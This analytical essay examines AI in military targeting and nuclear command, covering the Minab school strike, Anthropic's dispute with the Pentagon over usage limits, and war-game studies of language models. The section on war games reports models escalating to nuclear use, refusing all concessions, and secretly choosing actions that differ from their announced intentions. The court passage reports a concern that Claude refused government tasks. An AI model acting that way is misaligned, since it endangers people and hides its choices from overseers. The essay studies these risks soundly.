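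The army has been more open about the Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a system of this kind had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. In November 2023 the army said on its website that the goal was for the machine's recommendation to match a person's own identification completely. That goal could weaken human review as a safeguard, because analysts have a reason to agree with the machine if commanders treat every disagreement as a failure.

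Israel can discipline officers quickly when it chooses to. After its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers on 1 April 2024, it dismissed two officers within days. The officers had misread the situation, and investigators could establish who had seen what. Israel has not announced any similar action over a person wrongly named on a target list.

### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

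The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2026 it had its own walls and entrances, and satellite images showed a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noted some of the changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

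Several people could have caught the error. Staff at US Central Command were using Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps prepare targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven took minutes to do work that had taken hours in earlier wars, and that some staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence. When it didn't, they took this as reassurance, a typical case of automation bias. The Pentagon also had teams to look for civilians near targets, but it had cut their numbers, and none of their members reviewed the site.

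Accounts of Maven's role in the strike differ. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. The New Indian Express notes that nothing published establishes that software alone decided on the attack, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's opinion that the attack exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison with drones is slightly misleading, because the missiles hit the place that people had chosen, and the mistake was in what those people believed about it.

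According to Zee News, Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Yet after the attack it gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Their addition does not prove that Maven was defective without them. What the staff had learned about Maven matters more. If Palantir or an instructor had let them believe that it checked for stale data, some of the blame belongs to whoever did so. If the manual said that it didn't, the staff and their commanders were careless.

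The officer who approved the target had control but probably false information, like the Patriot crew in 2003. But the Patriot crew had only a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming at them, while the United States chose when to start bombing, and a school cannot move. According to the officials, staff had to hurry because the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. The people who set that pace, and those who cut the civilian-protection teams, therefore seem more to blame than whoever approved the school as one target among many.

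The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran had carried out the strike, and said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Cooper ordered the inquiry into the strike, which his own command had carried out. The officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but it was still unpublished on 23 October.

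On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the finding. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and an officer who honestly believed he was bombing a barracks could plead a mistake of fact. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so a trial there is unlikely. The claim against the United States as a state is stronger than one against an individual officer, because the duty to verify a target includes checking recent images of it.

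### Minutes for each target

A commander can calculate in advance whether his staff will have time to check the targets the software proposes. The number of reviewers he needs is the number of targets per day times the minutes each review takes, divided by the minutes each reviewer works per day, which is 480 for an eight-hour shift.

| Time for each target | Reviewers for 100 targets a day | Reviewers for 1,000 targets a day |
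|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 25 | 250 |

If two people must check each target independently, the workload doubles. These figures can help test a claim that people reviewed every target. For example, ten reviewers with 1,000 targets have less than five minutes for each, even without breaks. The figures do not describe Central Command's actual staff, who had presumably prepared many targets before the war.

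Suppose, with invented figures, that one target in 200 is actually a school or a clinic, so that a list of 1,000 contains five. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each target and catch one such error in ten, the army will bomb 4.5 of the five on average. If they spend half an hour on each and catch nine in ten, it will bomb 0.5. The longer reviews would require 62 more people working for one day and would prevent four attacks like the one on Minab. An army that triples its output of targets without hiring reviewers has therefore chosen to accept more errors, even if nobody recorded that decision.

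### What a supplier may refuse

Palantir defended itself by saying that it had not supplied the data. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried instead to limit how the Department of Defense could use its product. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

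The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes extensively from the letters and memos of the Department of War and Anthropic. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include a similar clause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to drop most of the company's restrictions but kept two. He wrote that these two came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the department's expertise in running its operations. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

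Hegseth gave him until 27 February. When Anthropic still refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products but gave the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and designated it a supply-chain risk. The disagreement was partly about fully autonomous weapons, which neither side said it wanted. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement".

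Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under different statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) openly sides with the Pentagon but clearly explains how the statutes differ. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises the appeals ruling.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
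|---|---|---|
| Statute | Concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate a system |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | None after delivery | Able to enforce its terms through training |
| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The courts' differing views of Anthropic's power over Claude can be reconciled. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. Its ban on autonomous warfare relied only on the customer's promise to comply. But Anthropic trains each model before delivery, and training can make a model refuse requests. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, said that Claude had refused some government tasks,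 and that the department reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

That is a serious worry, because a missile defence that refuses to fire can kill people too. Lin's partial answer was that the department tests every new version before using it, but tests cover only a sample of situations, as Parnas argued about missile defence. Still, if a supplier has openly stated its limits and an official installs the model in a missile battery anyway, the official is more to blame for the refusal than the supplier.

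The department also had a good objection to one of Anthropic's proposals. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders wanted it to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Anthropic's staff would have had to judge an operation within minutes, knowing less about it than the officers did. They would also have shared responsibility for the result without being accountable to voters or a military court.

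A fixed limit is easier to defend because it can be based on what has been tested, like the weight limit on a bridge. "Any lawful use" does not replace it, because the law governs whom an army may attack, not whether a model can recognise them. According to Anthropic's account of a meeting on 24 February, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth said that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that many other suppliers had never raised them. This may well be true, but it doesn't make Claude any more reliable. The department could instead have answered Amodei with its own test results.

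Other suppliers have accepted broader terms or said little. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Google had already removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published principles in February 2025.

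The California ruling still blocks the wider ban, but the Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

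Seventeen former security officials who support Anthropic argue that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Boyle*, a 1988 ruling, makes the problem worse because it protects a military contractor from lawsuits if, among other things, the contractor has warned the government of the dangers it knows about. A company that finds its model often mistakes surrendering soldiers for armed ones can mention this in a technical report, sell the model for any lawful use and, if courts apply *Boyle* to such software, be protected from claims by the soldiers' families. If it writes the same finding into the contract as a limit on use, it may lose its place as a supplier.

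## 2018 to 2026: artificial intelligence and the decision to use nuclear weapons

Anthropic wanted to keep its model out of weapons that fire without a person's approval. Several governments have similarly promised that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Most of these promises date from 2022 or later. In 2019, two American strategists publicly proposed leaving that decision to a machine.

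### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, both specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in August 2019 on War on the Rocks, a website about military strategy. They worried that an attack could kill American leaders before they could respond, because Russia and China were developing hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles that American sensors might detect late. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose a response that leaders had approved beforehand, and direct the nuclear forces.

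They took the name from the Soviet Union's Perimeter, but their system would have been more dangerous in one respect. It would have had to act before incoming missiles landed, which amounted to automatic launch on warning, so a false alarm could have set it off.

One advantage of setting the rules in peacetime is that a president can take months and hear many advisers, instead of having perhaps seven minutes to decide after a warning. Automation may also deter an enemy. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them.

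But a president who decides in advance how to respond to an attack cannot know whether a particular alarm is real, which is what the officers had to work out in 1960, 1979 and 1980. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wanted the armed forces to adopt AI widely but made an exception for nuclear command, and he rejected the proposal within weeks. Critics can also point out that missile submarines would survive a surprise attack and do not need to fire within minutes. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that the submarines still need an order, and that nobody might be left to give one. That is a good reason to protect the people who can give orders and their radio links, but a much weaker reason to do without those people.

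The system would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 and the system halves it. The system would then prevent one nuclear war every 2,000 years on average, and it would do more harm than good if it started wars more often than that. To be 95 per cent confident that it would start them less often, officials would need about 6,000 years of operation without a false launch. They could simulate those years, but only with the kinds of false alarm that somebody had foreseen, and the designers of the radar at Thule failed to foresee echoes from the moon.

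### The promises

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Also in 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly made a similar promise for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

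President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress included a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

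| Promise or demand | Who made it | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Policy that a later administration can replace |
| Joint statement, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
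| Biden and Xi, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| Defence act, 2024 | US Congress | The steps that carry out the president's decision | Statement of policy in American law |
| UN resolution, 2025 | General Assembly | The whole system of command, control and communications | Recommendation |

The American promise has outlasted the administration that made it. In October 2025, when President Trump was in office, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) repeated the 2022 wording almost exactly on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers.

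Biden and Xi's promise covered only the final decision, so a government could keep it while software did everything that led up to that decision. The Western promise also covers the actions that inform the decision, but only the "critical" ones, and each government judges for itself which those are. The word "involvement" is vague too, because it includes an officer who presses a key to pass on the computer's assessment.

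### What can happen before a person decides

AI could be used at four points in the process, three before the president's decision and one after it. It could interpret satellite or radar data and determine whether they show a missile. It could combine data from several sensors into one assessment (data fusion). It could draw up or rank the president's options. After the decision, it could route his order to the launch crews and check that it is genuine.

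Fusion is the least obvious danger. It can remove the independent check that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. In the earlier example, about 9 per cent of the alarms confirmed by a separate radar were real. If software instead interpreted faint radar echoes in the light of the satellite's warning, it might find a matching missile in one false alarm in 20 rather than one in 1,000. It would then confirm 500 of the 10,000 false alarms, and only about one confirmed alarm in 500 would be real, but the president would still hear that two sensors agreed.

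Software can also make a decision by not reporting an object. If it misclassifies a missile as a reflection or a meteor and filters it out, nobody learns that there was anything to decide. A promise about the decision to *use* nuclear weapons doesn't cover this filtering.

AI might still help. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, told a forum in New York in November 2026 that AI could process large amounts of data quickly and identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could also shorten the time for human deliberation (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Either could happen in Blair's timetable, where officers take about six minutes to assess a warning, reach the president and brief him. If software cut this to two, the president would have 11 minutes to think instead of seven, but only if commanders left him the extra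 time. Officers would also lose four minutes that they now use to look for errors.

A weapon may also keep moving after a person has decided to launch it. In 2018 President Putin announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, later named Poseidon, that is meant to cross an ocean by itself. Even if a person makes the decision to launch it, the crisis could end while the drone is still on its way, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone could then call it back.

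The promises ensure that someone can be identified afterwards as having made the decision to use nuclear weapons. They do much less to ensure that this person understood what he was doing, because neither he nor his briefers could check the software in the time available.

### The General Assembly's vote

Mexico proposed a broader rule in 2025, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. On 1 December, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) as resolution 80/23. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged nuclear-armed governments to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily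 tell other states how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows.

The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, and the final vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan, which are not on that list, therefore abstained.

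France, Britain and the United States said they opposed the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The objection is partly fair, since the text mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification, not for warning or safety. But it is an odd reason to vote against a demand so close to their own promise when they could have abstained.

The American delegation may have had a wider objection. It opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, saying it could lead towards "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A government with this view might resist even a rule it already follows, because it does not want the United Nations to set such rules.

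Publishing a policy would not prove that a government follows it. Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but they cannot see whether an officer in a bunker examines the data or only accepts the computer's summary. The Assembly's request is still useful for accountability. If a government has published which steps it reserves for people and who carries them out, after a near miss its parliament can ask those people what they did.

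### The talks of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without a consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so the treaty's members adopted no joint text on AI or any other subject.

The disarmament committee took up the subject again in October. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that on 19 October the Indian delegate, Manish Tewari, endorsed the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. India had not supported resolution 80/23, so it seems more willing to state the principle itself than to accept it from the Assembly. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control of military AI, while the United States said the UN was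 the wrong place to debate military "superintelligence".

On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control of their nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed countries stayed away from the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The strictest demands therefore still come from governments without nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian policy institute Observer Research Foundation, describes the same divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as a limit on the 2025 resolution.

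### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have begun to test how AI would behave if people let it decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They ask large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to play national leaders in a crisis.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early study of this kind, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Each of five models, all now outdated, controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, ten times from each of three starting situations. All five tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from GPT-4-Base, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

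In 2026 Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three newer language models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced an intention. It then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and the opponent saw only the result.

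| Share of each model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use are startlingly high. Payne also found that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, but that percentage is not the rate of nuclear use.

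The percentages in the bottom row come from only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of each model's game against itself, so 7 per cent is one appearance and 14 per cent is two. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised each choice to the top of the scale. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Claude's zero is not very reassuring, because a model that started such a war in 19 per cent of its games would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 14 without one.

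GPT-5.2 described its expanded campaign as controlled and strictly limited to military targets, just before an accident introduced by the program turned it into a total war. A human leader in that position could truthfully say he never ordered total war. But his blame would resemble that of the driver with epilepsy, because he had knowingly gone to a point where a single mistake would be catastrophic.

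GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against a rival. With a set final turn, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

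Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly.

### Why the games do not predict a war

A government would be in a very different position from these models. Nobody dies in the game and nothing happens after the last turn, so a player about to lose at a fixed deadline has little reason to hold back. A president who used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat would still have to face the retaliation. As in Wiener's war game, the result depends heavily on what the designer counts as winning.

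Some of the models' boldness also came from the scenario, in which Payne gave one of the two countries a leader inclined to take risks. The models had no cabinet or allies to consult, and no officer who might question an order. Much of the text from which they learned about nuclear crises was theory and fiction, and, like Wiener's machine, they had no real nuclear wars to learn from.

Comparing models with people in the same game removes some of these difficulties. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 using a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. But experts in a game are not risking their own cities either, so the study can show a difference between models and people but not what they would do in a real crisis. *The Nuclear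 Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends language model testing from escalation to decisions about proliferation and arms control.

The games are more useful for testing models as advisers than as commanders, because a government is far more likely to ask a model for options than to let it command. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that the advice could change sharply if a staff officer mentions a deadline in the question. A model's own warnings may not help much. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, but threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

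A president would find it harder to notice that concessions were missing. If software ranks 30 possible responses and always puts concessions last, and the briefing officer has time to present only the top four, the president will choose freely among four ways of continuing the fight. He will have kept every promise about human control, and the person who decided to show him only four options may never have known that this left out concessions.

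## 2012 to November 2026: the demand for human control and the Geneva talks

Governments that promised human control of nuclear weapons did not define it. Since 2012, officials, campaigners and diplomats have tried to define it for conventional weapons and have produced three rival phrases. Delegations in Geneva have argued for years about what these phrases should require and whether to make them law.

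### Judgment or control

The US Department of Defense published its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. If 20 missiles are approaching a ship, the captain's decision to switch on an automatic gun and let it choose its targets may be all the judgement she can exercise.

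Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input. Operators must have controls they can readily understand. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an emergency. The department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept its central phrase. The reviews matter more for responsibility than the phrase does, because they leave a record of who accepted the weapon. But the directive binds only US forces, and US officials can rewrite it.

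The campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013. Demanding control is different from demanding judgement, because an officer can judge a situation well, launch a weapon and then have no power over what it does. Conversely, the Patriot crew in 2003 could hold fire but had little information to base a judgement on.

Diplomats in Geneva combined the two ideas. The Group of Governmental Experts' draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegations had disagreed three months earlier about what this meant. By September 2026 the phrase had become "control and human judgment". "Human" no longer applied to both nouns, and "control" by itself could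 include control by software. A United Nations transcript records that Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave the most detailed account of what would make control meaningful. They adapted a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control what they do if they act from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. For example, a woman driving to work is in control if she would turn back on hearing that her child was ill, but not if she is under hypnosis and would keep driving.

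Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, and a system must meet both:

- Tracking: the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts around it, however much software and machinery lies between people and the result.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects.

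A system could meet both conditions with nobody watching it, and it could fail to meet them even if an officer approved every shot. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado failed the tracking condition. Its crew wanted to spare friendly aircraft, but the computer's criteria did not distinguish a descending jet from a missile.

Suppose a captain launches a loitering drone, which circles until it finds a tank or rocket launcher and then dives on it. Its software confines it to 10 square kilometres and makes it self-destruct harmlessly after 20 minutes. The captain wants to destroy launchers, spare civilians and accept any surrender. In tests, the drone sometimes misidentified lorries as launchers.

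| Place | What the captain has | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert that holds only enemy armour | Training and the test results | Met, unless a crew surrenders | Met |
| The same desert | No test results, because the maker kept them secret | Met, unless a crew surrenders | Not met by her |
| A road outside a market town | Training and the test results | Not met, because of the lorries | Met |
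| The same road | No test results | Not met | Not met by her |

The drone has the same limits in every case. In the desert it tracks the trained captain's reasons largely because she picked a place where its weakness does not matter. On the town road she lacks meaningful control over it, but there is no responsibility gap, because she knew about the lorries and sent it anyway. Tracing therefore does most to ensure that somebody is responsible, while tracking makes it less likely that a wrong will occur.

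The limits help less than they seem to. A square area of 10 square kilometres is about 3.2 kilometres across, and a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour crosses it in about three minutes. The captain can learn very little from surveillance pictures taken at launch about which lorries will be there in the nineteenth minute. She can learn more about people on foot, who would need nearly 40 minutes to cross.

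The time limit still reduces the danger. If 30 civilian lorries an hour use the road and the drone wrongly attacks one in every 200, it meets ten lorries in 20 minutes and has about a 5 per cent chance of attacking at least one. Over three hours, the chance would be about 36 per cent.

Tracing is also hard to achieve in an army because the necessary understanding may be split between people. An engineer may understand how the drone recognises launchers but have never heard of the town, while the captain knows the town but not the software. The army can address this by giving the captain the results in a form she can use, such as the one lorry in 200. If she doesn't read them, she was still "in a position to understand", so the condition is met. This is right as a rule about blame, since her ignorance was her own fault, but it doesn't protect the lorry drivers.

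### How much control is enough

A common objection is that the standard is so loose that almost any weapon could meet it. Responsiveness comes in degrees, and the two conditions do not specify how much is enough. People also disagree about which reasons are relevant. A general may count speed and the safety of his own troops as relevant reasons, while a farmer in the target area would not. Two governments could both endorse meaningful human control while one limited its drones to 20 minutes in the air and the other let them search a province all day.

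One answer is that the two conditions exclude the arrangement in the Patriot battery, which a rule requiring a human in the loop would have allowed. A weaker answer is that the law has many vague words, such as "reasonable", which courts make more precise by deciding cases. That works for car accidents, which reach court constantly, but courts have heard very few cases about how an army used a weapon, and governments have usually persuaded them not to decide those.

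Diplomats could also set numerical limits, as they did under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under its 1996 protocol on mines, no more than 10 per cent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A similar rule could set a maximum area, flight time and error rate for drones. Such limits would be harder to write, because engineers can test a mine's timer more easily than a drone's ability to recognise a lorry in every kind of light. A limit suited to a desert would also be too loose for a town. Still, a maximum would rule out the worst cases, and commanders could stay well below it.

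The December draft falls between a general phrase and a numerical rule. It lists measures that states should take:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission by itself, for example by learning during use;
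- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The captain's drone would satisfy most of this list. A drone confined to an area of 1,000 square kilometres, with ten hours of fuel, might too, because the list sets no maximum area or flight time. The restriction to military objects is the most demanding item. Read naturally, it excludes drones that hunt soldiers on foot, so it would prevent some attacks on soldiers trying to surrender.

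### From guiding principles to a clause

The convention dates from 1980 and has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided in 2016 to set up the expert group, after informal meetings.

In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. One was that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons must be retained, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle did not specify who must retain that responsibility. Under the December 2025 draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions, because neither responsibility nor accountability can pass to a machine. The draft also contains duties to train people,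 investigate incidents and suppress violations.

The group had to finish its text in the first week of September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine-made transcript, records delegations going through a revised version on 3 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes what was removed from the text before the group adopted its report.

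| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | States, parties to a conflict and individuals, for their decisions | Russia wanted both "responsible" and "accountable"; the United States asked for time to consider what "accountable" means |
| Accountability of individuals | States must ensure it, partly through a human chain of command | No objection on 3 September |
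| Clear controls, instructions and training | States should provide them | Russia and India wanted "are encouraged to"; Switzerland, Ireland and Sweden resisted |
| Violations of the law | States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress them | The United States wanted to cover only a state's own obligations, and Türkiye only its own territory |
| Incidents | States must have effective means to investigate, report and act | The chair removed those three tasks; Russia wanted "are encouraged to", the United States "need to", Panama "must" |
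| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | The chair deleted the paragraph |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | References cut |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard for them | Reference cut |
| Law that human control serves | All international law, especially international humanitarian law | Only international humanitarian law |

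Human Rights Watch does not list the principle that machines cannot take over responsibility among the deletions, and no delegation argued against it on 3 September. The arguments were about the practical duties around it. The American delegation said it accepted "must" only for existing legal obligations, and did not think that a duty to have internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents was one of them. This is a consistent way to summarize the law, but it means that the summary can add nothing to it.

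The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had the same problem with the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. He removed the paragraph and suggested it might return in future negotiations. New Zealand, Cuba, Chile and others regretted this.

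The American delegation asked whether "accountable" is another word for "responsible" or refers only to holding people to account for breaking a rule. The answer matters in practice. If the word refers only to rule-breaking, a captain whose drone fails unforeseeably has nothing to account for, but if it means a duty to explain, she and her superiors owe the victims' families an explanation even though nobody broke a rule.

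The sharpest disagreement was about a paragraph added in later drafts. The September version asked for systems to be adequately reliable, predictable and traceable. The chair had already removed "explainable". Türkiye objected that nobody can guarantee perfect predictability in a learning system. Israel found it unclear what standard "traceable" would set, and supported an American proposal to delete the paragraph. Pakistan answered that it was not asking for perfect predictability and would accept any qualifier, but it could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability.

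Pakistan's argument was stronger. A learning system cannot be perfectly predictable, but the draft could have required it to be "adequately" predictable, as it already did for reliability. Traceability is a much weaker requirement than predictability, because investigators need only be able to find out afterwards what the weapon detected and why it attacked. The recordings from USS *Vincennes* served a similar purpose in 1988. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report mentions none of the four qualities.

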